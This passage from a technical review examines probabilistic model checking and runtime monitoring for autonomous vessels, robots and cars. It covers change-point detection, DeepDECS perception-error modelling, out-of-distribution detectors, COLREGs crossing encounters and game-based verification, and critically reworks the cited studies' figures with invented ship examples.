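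In their own tests of the estimator for regular events, the interval converged on the true rate when the prior range contained it. Convergence took many more observations when the prior was strong but incorrect. They also list the number of unknown rates as a limitation, because each one adds to the onboard computation.

### When old observations mislead

More data help only if conditions have not changed since the data were collected. If a ship leaves port with thousands of observations of slow traffic, its estimates will adjust slowly to fast traffic, because the old observations outweigh the new ones.

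*Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues, 2020) adds a method for deciding when to discard past observations. With a set of priors, the interval for a probability normally narrows as observations accumulate, but it starts to widen if the observed frequency moves outside the range of the prior guesses. The method uses this widening as an alarm, which takes little computation.

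When the alarm goes off, the program considers every possible date for the change and computes how well the data fit one frequency before that date and another after it. It uses the best-fitting dates to estimate when the change happened and to set a new prior range for the probability. It then reruns the estimates using only the observations from the estimated date onward.

In the main test, the true probability jumped from 0.3 to 0.7 at observation 500, and the prior range was 0.2 to 0.4. The alarm came at observation 690. The program dated the change to observation 504 and gave a new range of 0.508 to 0.740. The delay arose because, after 500 observations at 0.3, it takes about 167 more at 0.7 to raise the overall frequency above 0.4, and random variation added a few more.

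| Change in the true probability | Alarm at observation | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 at 500 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 at 500 | 976 | 492 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 at 500 | none | – |
| 0.3 to 0.7 at 500, back to 0.3 at 600 | none | – |
| 0.3 to 0.7 at 100 | 131 | 93 |

The program misses the step to 0.4 because the overall frequency approaches 0.4 without passing it. Zhao and colleagues detected this change at observation 924 by using only the latest 500 observations. With a narrower prior range, the program detected the start of the brief jump but not its end. With both adjustments, it raised four false alarms on a probability that never changed. They report that the false alarms did little harm because the interval still nearly always contained the true value.

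They also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that measures properties of the sea such as salinity. After 300 seconds, one sensor slowed from six measurements a second to two. The alarm came at 358 seconds, and the program dated the fault to 299 seconds. The new range of rates showed that the vehicle was no longer taking the required 20 good measurements per ten metres, so it had to switch to another sensor. Because the program had dated the fault, the vehicle could also go back and measure the stretch it had covered between the fault and the alarm.

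A failure at sea does far more harm than a minute of poor salinity data, and the method can detect a rise in the frequency of failures only by counting them. Suppose the invented ship's risk from Close was 0.01 during 500 observations in port, with an upper prior guess of 0.015, and doubles to 0.02 at sea. The overall frequency reaches 0.015 only after about 500 further observations of Close, in which the ship would fail ten times on average. The method is therefore no use for detecting a rise in collisions, or even near-collisions. It is much better suited to the harmless entries in the table, such as how often a vessel appears or how often the time to collision goes from long to short. These frequencies change as soon as the traffic does, and a ship can observe them all day without a collision.

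### A trial in Loch Ness

In *Probabilistic Planning for AUV Data Harvesting from Smart Underwater Sensor Networks*, Budd, Salavasidis and colleagues (2022) moved their planner from simulation to a trial in Loch Ness, Scotland. They used a small, cheap underwater vehicle called an ecoSUB and five sensors on the lake bed. The vehicle had 75 minutes to collect the most valuable data it could over slow acoustic links. Records of unusual events were worth five points per byte, and routine measurements one. The vehicle had no advance information about how much data each sensor held.

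This is a planning problem, so the model is a Markov decision process. Budd and colleagues estimated its navigation probabilities by simulating many attempts at each leg of the route and recording where the vehicle ended up and how long it took. Currents and steering errors matter a great deal because, without outside help, a low-cost vehicle's position can be wrong by 10 to 30% of the distance travelled. PRISM then found the plan with the highest expected score, which the vehicle carried as a lookup table of about one gigabyte.

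For comparison, the vehicle also made a simple tour intended to give each sensor equal time. It ran each approach once, with the same data in the sensors.

| | Planned | Simple tour |
|---|---|---|
| Loch Ness, one run each | 8,860 | 5,256 |
| Simulation, average of 20 runs each | 7,939 | 5,527 |
| Simulation, standard deviation | 800 | 1,454 |

The planned vehicle scored 69% more in the lake and 44% more in simulation. It skipped the furthest sensor, although that sensor had event data to collect, and used the time on the others. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite the trial, which compared one run of each approach, as an example of probabilistic model checking outperforming hand-designed behaviour in a real system.

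Budd and colleagues adjusted both of their simulators to match their experience in the trials, so the simulated scores weren't predictions made in advance. They don't report the expected score that PRISM computed before the vehicle went into the water. One run would also be weak evidence of whether an expected score was accurate, since the score of the simulated tour alone varied by well over a thousand points from run to run.

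The lake trials were also an easy test of the navigation probabilities. The vehicle tried to get a position fix from the sensors every three seconds, so its main uncertainty was what data the sensors held, which the researchers had chosen themselves. In simulations with less frequent fixes, both approaches scored lower, but the planned one's lead grew. This is good evidence that planning for uncertainty is worthwhile when uncertainty is high, provided that the simulator is roughly right.

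A plan can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as the model ranks better actions above worse ones. A model that overestimates every leg's chance of success by the same amount may still do that. Checking a minimum-success requirement takes more accurate probabilities, because an error of 0.02 in the result can turn a pass into a failure. To test the probabilities, the researchers would have had to record how often each leg ended at each waypoint and compare the counts with the model. This takes many runs. If the model predicted that a leg would succeed 90% of the time and the vehicle succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would still run from 0.68 to 0.99.

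## A car that monitors its driver, and the problem of misread situations

Every check so far assumes that the vehicle identifies its situation correctly. A ship does this from its sensors and can get it wrong. If it mistakes a short time to collision for a long one, an error its Markov chain has no state for, it may hold its course when it should turn.

In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) include such mistakes in the Markov chain. Their method, DeepDECS, is for vehicles that use a neural network to sort sensor readings into a few classes. The network learns this from examples and always makes some errors. They tested the method on a mobile robot that may collide with another machine, and on a car that monitors whether its driver is paying attention.

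### From error counts to transition probabilities

The robot travels between waypoints in a warehouse. At each waypoint, it looks for another moving machine, which is nearby with probability 0.8. If one is nearby, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. The network classifies the encounter as a collision course or clear, and the controller either sends the robot on or makes it wait five seconds and look again.

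Calinescu and colleagues ran the trained network on 49,000 simulated encounters for which they knew the right answer. It missed 533 of the 5,621 collision courses, or 9.5%, and raised a false alarm in 9,713 of the 43,379 clear encounters, or 22%.

If perception were perfect, the chain would have one transition to "collision course", with probability 0.25. DeepDECS splits this transition in two. One is for a collision course that the network classifies correctly, with probability 0.25 × 0.905 = 0.226, and the other is for a collision course that it misclassifies as clear, with probability 0.25 × 0.095 = 0.024. Each state records both the true class and the network's output, because whether the robot collides depends on the true class but the controller can use only the output to make its decision.

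Another option is a partially observable Markov decision process, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe as a model for autonomous systems with unreliable sensors. Calinescu and colleagues used a Markov chain with adjustable probabilities instead, because the available tools for partially observable models could not find controllers for such complex combinations of requirements.

### Checking each output

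DeepDECS runs quick checks on each output while the vehicle operates, so it can treat some outputs as more doubtful than others instead of applying an average error rate to all of them. The network computes a probability for each class, and an output passes the confidence check if the highest corrected probability is at least 0.8. It passes the robustness check if no small change to the input would change the output.

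The researchers then count errors separately for outputs that pass and outputs that don't. These are the counts for the confidence check:

| True class | "Collision", passes | "Clear", passes | "Collision", doesn't pass | "Clear", doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,786 | 353 |
| Clear | 1,266 | 25,095 | 8,447 | 8,571 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the chain's transition probabilities. For example, the network labels a collision course "clear" and passes the check with probability 180/5,621 = 0.032. The paper's worked example divides by the total for each group instead. In clear encounters, this shows that the network is right 95% of the time when its output passes the check and 50% when it doesn't. These percentages show how useful the check is, but an engineer would have to weight them by the size of each group before using them as transition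 probabilities.

A cautious controller can now send the robot on only after a "clear" result passes the check. The next table compares this controller with three others at a single waypoint, using the paper's probabilities and times.

| Controller | Probability of no collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect perception; waits on every collision course | 1 | 11.2 s |
| No check; waits after every "collision" | 0.972 | 12.3 s |
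| Confidence check; goes only after a "clear" that passes | 0.988 | 14.0 s |
| No check; also waits after 83% of "clear" outputs | 0.988 | 22.6 s |

The check lowers the risk of a collision from 2.8% to 1.2% and costs 1.7 seconds. Without it, the controller could reach the same level only by distrusting most "clear" outputs at random, which would cost more than ten seconds. (These figures count a trip with no other machine nearby as safe. The PRISM listing in the 2024 paper counts it as a collision if the robot sets off at its first look, probably by mistake, since no controller could then do better than 0.8.)

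All four controllers exceed the required minimum of 0.9. But Calinescu and colleagues state this minimum for a whole journey, and the chain covers only one waypoint. A robot that only just met the minimum at each of ten waypoints would complete the journey without a collision 35% of the time. The controller with the confidence check would do so 89% of the time.

To find good controllers, they tried all combinations of waiting probabilities in steps of 0.1 and kept those that no other combination beat on both safety and time. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version with fewer data and a minimum of 0.75, measured how far such controllers were from the best ones possible with perfect perception. The average distance was 0.20 with no check, 0.14 with the confidence check,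 0.13 with the robustness check and 0.11 with both, so adding a second check helped much less than adding the first.

They also ran the controllers in their simulator on journeys of up to 10,000 waypoints, and the results approached the predictions as the journeys got longer. This is good evidence that the chain describes the simulated robot, but it is no evidence about a real one, because the error rates came from the same simulator.

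Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is always wrong helps, just as people could plan around a forecast that always predicted rain on dry days and sun on wet ones. But the proof assumes the error rates are known exactly. In practice they are estimated from test cases, which each new check divides into smaller groups, and some groups may contain only a handful of cases from a rare class.

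### Judging the driver

The car drives itself in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Sensors record the driver's eye movements, heart rate and skin response, along with data about the car. A network uses these data to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller responds with any combination of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts, including none, which gives eight choices. The worst error is to classify an inattentive driver as attentive, because the controller may then give no alert.

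Too many alerts annoy the driver, so the requirements limit nuisance as well as risk. The car assesses the driver every four seconds, or 675 times in a 45-minute trip. Over that trip, the expected risk may be at most 100 points and the expected nuisance at most 6,000. These limits apply to expected totals, not probabilities. The modeller assigns points to states or transitions, and PRISM computes the expected sum.

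Calinescu and colleagues first designed controllers on the assumption that the network was always right. None of these met both limits, even by the model's own predictions. (For the robot, two did meet its minimum. The network's false alarms had made collision courses seem more common than they were, so the predictions were too pessimistic.)

With the error rates in the chain, the search found controllers that met both limits. Their average distance from the best controllers under perfect perception was 300 with no check, 78 with the robustness check, 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both. Risk is limited to 100 points, so a distance of 300 must come mostly from nuisance. The drop to 41 is therefore mainly evidence that the checks reduce unnecessary alerts, and gives little indication of how much safer they make the car.

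The checks took at most 110 milliseconds per output, which is fast enough for a car that assesses its driver every four seconds. But the driver results come from the model alone, and the network's training and test data came from a driving-simulator study. If people behave differently on a real road, the error rates will differ too. Calinescu and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only if the test data represent the operational design domain, and give the example of a vision system trained in summer and then used in snow.

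### A ship that misreads one encounter in 20

The same reasoning applies to the invented ship. Suppose its figures from port for the situation Close, where the time to collision is short, came from tests with correct readings. In those tests, the ship always turned away, and its risk of failure was 0.01 per step.

At sea, the ship reads the short time to collision as long in 5% of cases and doesn't turn. Say it then fails with probability 0.21, stays in Close with probability 0.08 and returns to Clear with probability 0.71. Its true risk per step in Close is

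0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.21 = 0.02.

The true probability of failure within 50 steps from Clear is 0.049, about twice the 0.025 that the model checker computes from the engineers' test figures.

| Short time read as long | True risk per step in Close | Success from Clear | Success from Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.010 | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| 1% of cases | 0.012 | 0.970 | 0.958 |
| 5% of cases | 0.020 | 0.951 | 0.931 |
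| 10% of cases | 0.030 | 0.927 | 0.898 |

A 1% error rate is enough to violate the 0.96 requirement from Close, and the robot's network missed 9.5% of collision courses. The effect of errors depends on how much the manoeuvre reduces the risk of failure. If a ship that didn't turn failed with probability 0.02 instead of 0.21, misreading 5% of cases would raise the risk only from 0.010 to 0.0105.

The computed figure is wrong because the tests left out the sensors. If testers run the complete ship and log each step under the true situation, the 0.02 appears in the table without any special treatment. They can do this in a simulator, where they know the position of every vessel. A ship updating its own table at sea has only its sensor readings, so it logs a misread Close as Clear. In this example, just over half of the failures follow a misreading (0.0105 of the 0.02), and the ship would log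 all of those under Clear. An engineer would see an unexplained risk in open water and a row for Close that looked as safe as it did in port.

Misreading a situation also weakens the repair that Vázquez and colleagues propose. When the software closes the situation Close, the computed success probability rises to 1, but the ship stops only if it recognises that it is in Close. Even if every stop works, a ship that starts in Clear still has a probability of about 0.01 of failing within 50 steps.

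These calculations treat each reading as independent of the last, which is optimistic for long encounters. If a vessel approaches over ten observations and each has a separate 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 10⁻¹³. If the cause persists, as with a small wooden boat that barely shows up on radar, the chance could be close to 5%. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by estimating separate error rates for each environmental condition. A ship could have one table of error rates for clear weather and another for fog, but testers would have to fill in 17 × 17 = 289 entries for each table covering 17 situations.

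### Surroundings that fit no listed situation

An error table still covers only the listed situations. In the augmented grid of Vázquez and colleagues, the probabilities of the listed situations and failures already sum to one in each row. A missing situation has no column in the table, so no transition can lead to it, and no row, so the chain doesn't describe what would happen next. An engineer can't ask about it in PCTL either, because the formulas refer to labels on states and there is no state to label.

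The modeller can add a state called Other to cover the missing situations, but its row in the table would have to describe what happens after events as different as a mine, a seaplane and a fallen crane. The modeller can treat Other as a failure, as with the warehouse's untested situations, but this means assuming the outcome rather than measuring it.

The ship may not detect that it is in an unlisted situation, because its three features produce a reading for almost anything. A drifting cargo container belongs to neither vessel type, so the ship might record (none, none, long) and carry on. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that a system might not be equipped to detect conditions outside its operational design domain. Their trials changed only the probabilities in the existing table, so none included an unlisted situation.

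### A digital twin that watches for unusual motion

An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when new data look unlike the data that engineers collected in normal conditions. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) presents one called ODDIT. It is a digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the vessel and uses its live data.

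ODDIT has two neural networks. The first takes the last 60 seconds of the vessel's motion and control settings and predicts its motion over the next 60. The second compresses the predicted motion into a few numbers and reconstructs the motion from them. Because the second network was trained only on normal motion, it reconstructs unusual motion badly. ODDIT raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations above the average for normal data.

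Isaku and colleagues tested the detector on five simulated vessels, from a 1.6-metre underwater vehicle to a 175-metre container ship. For each of four vessels, they generated 30 routes, trained the networks on 20 and added two-minute disturbances to the other ten. In the rudder tests, three vessels steered in zigzags. The table shows the percentage of normal samples that the detector correctly classifies as normal when its threshold is set to detect 95% of the disturbed ones.

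| Disturbance | Vessel | Normal samples left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the position readings | Mariner cargo ship | 83–92% |
| | Two underwater vehicles and a small surface vessel | 94–99% |
| Rudder angles of 40–50° instead of 10–30° | Mariner cargo ship | 65–99% |
| | Container ship | 68–89% |
| | Remus 100 underwater vehicle | 71–98% |
| Current of 0.65 instead of 0.5 m/s | Two underwater vehicles and a small surface vessel | Over 99.7% |

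The data have one sample per second, so 83% means about 600 false alarms an hour, and even 99.7% means about ten. A human operator would treat many of these as a single alarm because they would come in quick succession, but a ship that made a crash stop at every alarm would make little progress.

The networks may also have contributed little to the excellent results for the current. Isaku and colleagues list current speed among the control data, and it stays very close to 0.5 in the normal sample they print. If the detector received this value, a simple alarm at 0.6 would have worked just as well. They attribute the result to sharp changes in the vessel's sideways motion and roll. The data also include the rudder angle, and an alarm at 35 degrees should have caught most of the extreme swings with hardly any false alarms, whereas ODDIT wrongly flagged up to 35% of normal samples.

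The results measure how well ODDIT separates normal from disturbed data, not how many seconds of warning a crew would get. A prediction 60 seconds ahead can't account for a sensor fault that hasn't started. Once the fault starts, the prediction may give the crew time to act before the vessel strays far from its route.

ODDIT monitors the vessel's own motion and controls, so it would not detect the drifting container until the ship hit it or swerved. It could still help a ship that relies on a Markov chain, because a steering fault or a strong current changes how the ship responds in every situation. An alarm would therefore be a reason to stop trusting all of the chain's transition probabilities.

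### What a detector adds to a safety argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how such detectors can support safety claims. It starts from the premise that a safety claim holds only inside the operational design domain, so someone has to notice when the vehicle leaves it. A car built for Europe leaves its domain when it meets a Chinese traffic sign. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the network may have had too few examples to learn it. The alarm may look the same in both cases, but more training data would fix the problem with the rare European sign, whereas the Chinese sign requires a decision about where the car may drive.

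Before a vehicle enters service, engineers can run detectors on the test data to find parts of the domain with too few examples, then collect more or narrow the domain. In operation, an alarm can call a human operator or trigger a fallback. Repeated alarms can show that the network and the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough) need updating. Hodge and colleagues want engineers to set a measurable target from the start, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. The figures for ODDIT are in this form, so an engineer could compare them directly with a target.

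A detector that meets the target may still handle something new poorly. Hodge and colleagues warn that detectors can perform well on the kinds of unusual data they were trained on and poorly on others. They also cite a comparison of several detection methods in which none was best for every dataset and network. The 95% detection rate in the ODDIT tests applies to three kinds of disturbance that the researchers chose. Nobody has measured the rate for a drifting container, so an engineer who put 0.95 into the chain for it would be guessing.

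## Crossing encounters studied from the inside

Even if a ship identifies every situation correctly, its log contains very little about an encounter. When one type-B vessel crosses the ship's path, the log might show (none, low, long), then (none, low, short), then (none, low, long) again. The log doesn't show which vessel passed ahead, whether the ship turned or slowed down, or how close the two vessels came.

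*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) summarises the COLREGs rules for two power-driven vessels that may soon collide on the open sea. The encounter is a crossing, a head-on meeting or an overtaking. In a crossing, the vessel that has the other on its starboard (right) side gives way. A give-way vessel must change course clearly enough for the other to notice, and a stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed until the danger has passed.

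### A boat and an intruder, modelled with clocks

*Verifying Collision Avoidance Behaviours for Unmanned Surface Vehicles using Probabilistic Model Checking* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, Cranfield University, 2016) models an unmanned boat whose path crosses that of another vessel, the intruder. The boat can speed up and cross first, slow down and cross second, or turn right. A turn may go as planned or put the boat on an unexpected path.

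The intruder keeps a constant speed for a fixed interval, then picks a new speed at random between a minimum and a maximum, independently of the last one. After many intervals, its position along its path follows a bell curve. (The printed formula for the curve's width leaves out the length of the interval, so it holds only when the interval is one unit of time.)

The independence of the speeds greatly affects how likely the intruder is to stray from its expected position. Suppose it travels at 4 to 6 metres per second and changes speed independently every ten seconds. After five minutes it has covered 1,500 metres on average, with a standard deviation of only 32 metres, because fast and slow intervals cancel out. The chance that it is more than 100 metres further along than expected is below 0.1%. If it instead picks one speed and keeps it, as most ships do, that chance is one in three.

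Lu and colleagues model both vessels as probabilistic timed automata. Like a Markov chain, such a model has states and transition probabilities, but it also has clocks that measure elapsed time. A condition on a transition sets the earliest time it can happen, and a condition on a state sets the latest time the model can remain in it. In their introductory example, a message gets through with probability 0.95. If it is lost, the sender waits four to six time units and tries again.

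The intruder's automaton has seven states that track its progress along its path. Two count as dangerous, and when the intruder is in either, the boat has to choose a manoeuvre. In the diagrams, the boat is the stand-on vessel, so under the COLREGs it should first hold its course and speed. It may manoeuvre only once the intruder has evidently failed to give way, and Lu and colleagues don't discuss how the boat would recognise that failure.

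They also report no collision probability for the crossing. Their numbers come from a simpler case, in which the boat moves through a small grid with one position blocked by a fixed obstacle. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.84134 that the boat reaches the far corner within 30 minutes, and 0.05184 that it does so within 15.

Unlike the ship's 50 steps, these limits are in minutes. Each move can take any time within a range, and the model has no probabilities for these durations. According to the study's table, the five moves of the fastest route take 21 to 31 minutes even if the boat never strays, so the chance of arriving within 30 minutes must depend heavily on the durations. A model checker can compute the lowest and highest probability over all permitted durations, but Lu and colleagues give one figure without explaining which it is.

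### How long a situation lasts

A Markov chain does not record how long a situation has lasted, so a situation can last longer than one step only through repeated random transitions back to itself. This gives strange results for an approaching ship. At a closing speed of 20 knots, a vessel two nautical miles away arrives in six minutes. In a chain with one-minute steps, a 5/6 probability of staying in the situation at each step gives the matching average of six steps.

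The chain gets the average duration of the approach right, but its individual durations are badly wrong. In the chain, the approach ends within one minute with probability 17% and within three minutes with probability 42%, although the vessel would need a closing speed of 40 knots to arrive in three minutes. It lasts more than 12 minutes with probability 11%. If the ship needs three minutes to turn out of the way, it runs out of time in 42% of the chain's encounters, although in reality it always has time to spare.

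In a timed automaton, the modeller can require the approach to last between five and seven minutes. A modeller can also imitate a clock in a Markov chain by splitting the approach into six consecutive one-minute situations, provided that the ship's sensors can distinguish them.

### A monitor in a test pool

Ten years after the Cranfield study, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, tested a monitor for crossing and head-on encounters on a one-metre model tug in a laboratory pool. The tug crosses the pool at about 0.1 metres per second and meets a 2.6-metre model drillship. The researchers can add waves.

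They write the rules in signal temporal logic, whose G operator resembles the one in PCTL but covers a period in seconds. The formula for a crossing requires three conditions to hold throughout the period from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds ahead:

- The other vessel is in a sector that runs from just right of the bow to slightly behind the beam.
- It is heading across the tug's path.
- The two vessels' relative speed is high enough to cover the distance between them in ten seconds.

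The third condition ignores the direction of movement, so two vessels moving apart can also satisfy it. The other two conditions exclude many of those cases.

The result is a margin instead of a verdict. A positive margin means that the encounter exists, and a larger number means that it would take a bigger change to end it. To compute the margin, the monitor has to predict where the other vessel will be. Dietrich and colleagues use reachable sets, which are regions that should contain nearly all the positions, headings and speeds the vessel could have at a given moment. They prepare these sets in advance:

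1. They drive the real vessel across the pool about 100 times with random commands, and compare its motion with a simulator's equations. The unexplained part is the disturbance from waves and modelling errors. They record its smallest and largest values.
2. They run 1,500 simulations with disturbances drawn evenly from that range and with random commands, and fit the smallest ellipsoids that contain the results.
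3. They run another 1,500 simulations and count how many leave the ellipsoids.

The third step provides the statistical guarantee. If all 1,500 new runs had stayed inside the ellipsoids, the researchers could have concluded that the true share of runs that leave is at most 1.4%, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. Some runs evidently did leave, because the researchers' reported limits for the full 2.5 seconds range from 2.6% to 4.5%.

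The guarantee covers the simulator, and it extends to the pool only if the simulated disturbances match the real ones. Dietrich and colleagues checked this afterwards and found that the disturbance went outside the assumed range in two of 60 trials with waves. They point out that a vessel can stay inside its reachable set even then. But this was an easy test, because the disturbances came from the same pool and the same kind of waves as the calibration.

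During a run, the monitor computes the lowest and highest margins over the reachable set. The tug turns right by about 46 degrees as soon as the highest margin is positive, meaning that at least one possible movement of the other vessel would create an encounter. The turn therefore depends on the worst case in the set, although the set comes from random commands.

The researchers compared this monitor with two others. One applies the same formulas to a single prediction, the centre of each reachable set. The other uses the time to the closest point of approach, a common measure at sea, calculated from the vessels' present positions and movements.

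| Encounter | Monitor | Average time until the tug turns, still water / waves | Collisions, still water | Collisions, waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Closest approach | 4.00 s / 2.95 s | 0 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| | Single prediction | 7.80 s / 8.64 s | 0 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| | Reachable sets | 4.70 s / 5.54 s | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Crossing | Closest approach | 4.95 s / 4.89 s | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
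| | Single prediction | 6.18 s / 5.50 s | 1 of 14 | 1 of 12 |
| | Reachable sets | 4.04 s / 5.61 s | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The tug went through 40 encounters with each monitor. It had no collisions when the monitor used reachable sets, one when it used the closest approach and five when it used the single prediction. The gap between five and none is fairly good evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps, since luck alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20, but the gap between one and none is no evidence of a difference. Forty encounters without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 7%. The tug would need 74 encounters in a row without a collision to support a minimum success probability of 0.96 per encounter at 95% confidence.

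In Dietrich and colleagues' own table, their monitor is the slowest of the three to detect crossings in waves, although they write that it consistently detects encounters earlier than the others. The closest-approach monitor is faster in three of the four settings, though they found that it sometimes reacted too early or too late. The timing also depends on the parameters. In simulation, changing the ten seconds in the third condition to 20 made the tug turn after 4.0 seconds instead of 6.8.

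The 2.5-second prediction would also have to be much longer at sea. Under the usual scaling rule for ship models, time grows with the square root of length, so 2.5 seconds corresponds to about 22 seconds for a 200-metre ship, which is too little time for it to turn clear.

The grid used by Vázquez and colleagues would group many of these encounters into one situation, so the chain would have a single failure probability for all of them. For the single-prediction monitor, that probability would be 5 in 40, or 12.5%, although the tug collided in three of its eight head-on encounters in waves and in none of the six in still water.

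### Closing or moving away

Two ships a mile apart may be about to meet or may have just passed each other. In the warehouse grid of Proma and colleagues, "another vehicle is present" covers both cases. The ship's grid separates them better, because a vessel that is moving away has no time to collision and presumably counts as "long". But a distant vessel that is approaching also counts as "long".

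An invented example shows what happens when one situation covers both vessels that are closing and vessels that are moving away. At each step, a ship in Clear has a probability of 0.05 of meeting another vessel, which is always closing at first. While the vessel is closing, the ship fails with probability 0.01 per step, and the vessel passes and starts to move away with probability 0.50. Otherwise the vessel keeps closing. A vessel that is moving away can't cause a failure, and it is gone at the next step with probability 0.50.

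Testers who don't distinguish the two cases record a single situation, Near. On average, the other vessel is closing during half of the steps spent in Near, so the testers correctly find an average failure probability of 0.005 and an average probability of 0.25 of returning to Clear.

| Starting point | Failure within 3 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Other vessel closing | 1.73% | 0.945 |
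| Other vessel moving away | 0.03% | 0.963 |
| Near (cases not distinguished) | 1.16% | 0.947 |

Starting from Clear, the two chains have nearly the same probability of success over 50 steps, 0.961 and 0.962. An engineer who only needs to know how a voyage will go on average loses little by merging the cases.

The repair loop of Vázquez and colleagues uses the chain differently, to predict what will happen from the current situation. With a minimum of 0.96, Near fails the requirement, so the software searches for situations to close and closes Near. The ship would then make a crash stop even if the other vessel had already passed. If the other vessel is still approaching, the merged chain leads to the same decision but underestimates the immediate risk by a third.

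Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators*, explain where the problem comes from. In their example, a point moves round a circle, advancing at each step by a quarter turn plus a random extra of up to 18 degrees. Its next position depends only on its present one, so it has no memory. An observer divides the circle into two regions and records only which region the point is in. The point sometimes moves from the second region to the first, but never on the step right after it enters the second from the first. The observer therefore needs the last two entries to predict the next one.

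The motion of ships could be memoryless if the state included every position, heading, speed and intention. Memory becomes necessary when the modeller groups many such states into one situation. The resulting chain can also contain paths that no real ship could follow. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems* (2022) warns that a Markov chain built this way may have properties that the original system lacks.

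Both papers add memory by making each state a sequence of recent observations. With 17 possible situations, defining the ship's state as the last two would give up to 289 rows, and the last three would give up to 4,913. Adding a feature for whether the nearest vessel is closing would solve this problem and only double the grid.

### Decisions treated as chances

If one captain in 20 fails to give way during testing, the chain for the invented ship uses that same 1-in-20 chance for every encounter. This may be reasonable for a large number of unrelated ships, but it is much less reasonable for a single strait where local ferry captains may routinely hold their course and expect everyone else to move.

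A review of autonomous-ship interfaces, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. Collision reports don't show how often captains break the rules, because they leave out encounters that ended without a collision.

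In a Markov decision process, the modeller can list the other captain's possible actions without giving them probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define verification of such a model as checking that a requirement holds for every possible way of making the choices. The computation is nearly the same as before, except that at each step the program calculates the weighted sum for each action and keeps the worst result.

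Suppose that when the ship is in Close, the intruder can either give way or hold its course, and the ship has two possible manoeuvres. The table gives the risk of failure per step for each combination. As before, the ship goes from Clear to Close with probability 0.05, stays in Close with probability 0.08 and otherwise returns to Clear.

| Ship's manoeuvre | Risk if the intruder gives way | Risk if it holds its course | Success from Clear over 50 steps if 5% hold their course | Worst case |
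|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.978 | 0.816 |
| Turn right | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.973 | 0.927 |

With the probabilities from testing, both manoeuvres meet the 0.96 minimum, and slowing down is slightly better. In the worst case, where every intruder holds its course, both miss the minimum, and turning right is far better.

Turning right becomes the better choice once more than about 9% of intruders hold their course. If 20% do, the ship meets the minimum by turning right (0.965) but not by slowing down (0.951). An engineer who isn't sure whether the true share is 5% or 20% should therefore prefer the turn, which is only slightly worse if the share is low. An engineer using the Markov chain alone would have chosen to slow down.

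The model is a game when one side picks the best manoeuvre against the worst response. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe turn-based games and games with simultaneous moves, and an extension of PRISM can solve both.

Shokri-Manninen, Vain and Waldén (2020), in *Formal Verification of COLREG-Based Navigation of Maritime Autonomous Systems*, modelled a crossing as a game with clocks. The give-way ship can change course or speed. The stand-on ship is the opponent, heavily weighted towards holding its course. The tool UPPAAL STRATEGO first found a strategy for the give-way ship that always avoids a collision. The weights don't affect this result, because the strategy must work whatever the opponent does. The tool then searched for the safe strategy that used the least fuel, and the give-way ship changed course more often than speed. This was to be expected, because the researchers had assigned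 a higher rate of fuel use to changing speed.

A proof that ships never collide is a much stronger result than a success probability of 0.96, but this one applies to simplified ships. In the model, a ship takes up its new heading in a single update, although the researchers note that a real ship can need minutes to change course. The model also leaves out sensor errors. *Formal Development of Multi-vessel Navigation* (Shokri-Manninen, Vain and Waldén, 2021) extended the game to several vessels.

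The worst case can also be too severe to be useful. If the intruder's possible actions include chasing the ship, no controller for a slow cargo vessel will meet any reasonable minimum. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) make a more moderate assumption in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. Each vessel in their game has private goals but ranks the law above them, and avoiding collisions above everything else.

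This ranking helps when the rules conflict, which can happen because the COLREGs are written for pairs of vessels. A ship may have to hold its course for an overtaking vessel and, at the same time, turn right for a crossing one. In seven encounters with two to four vessels, Lercher and colleagues showed for every broken rule that the vessel either had no way to obey it or was following another rule that didn't rank below it. They could also identify vessels that departed from the agreed plan. Their results don't include collision probabilities, so they can't replace a minimum-success requirement, but they could help an engineer decide which actions to allow the other vessels.

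### Measuring the cost of coarse situations

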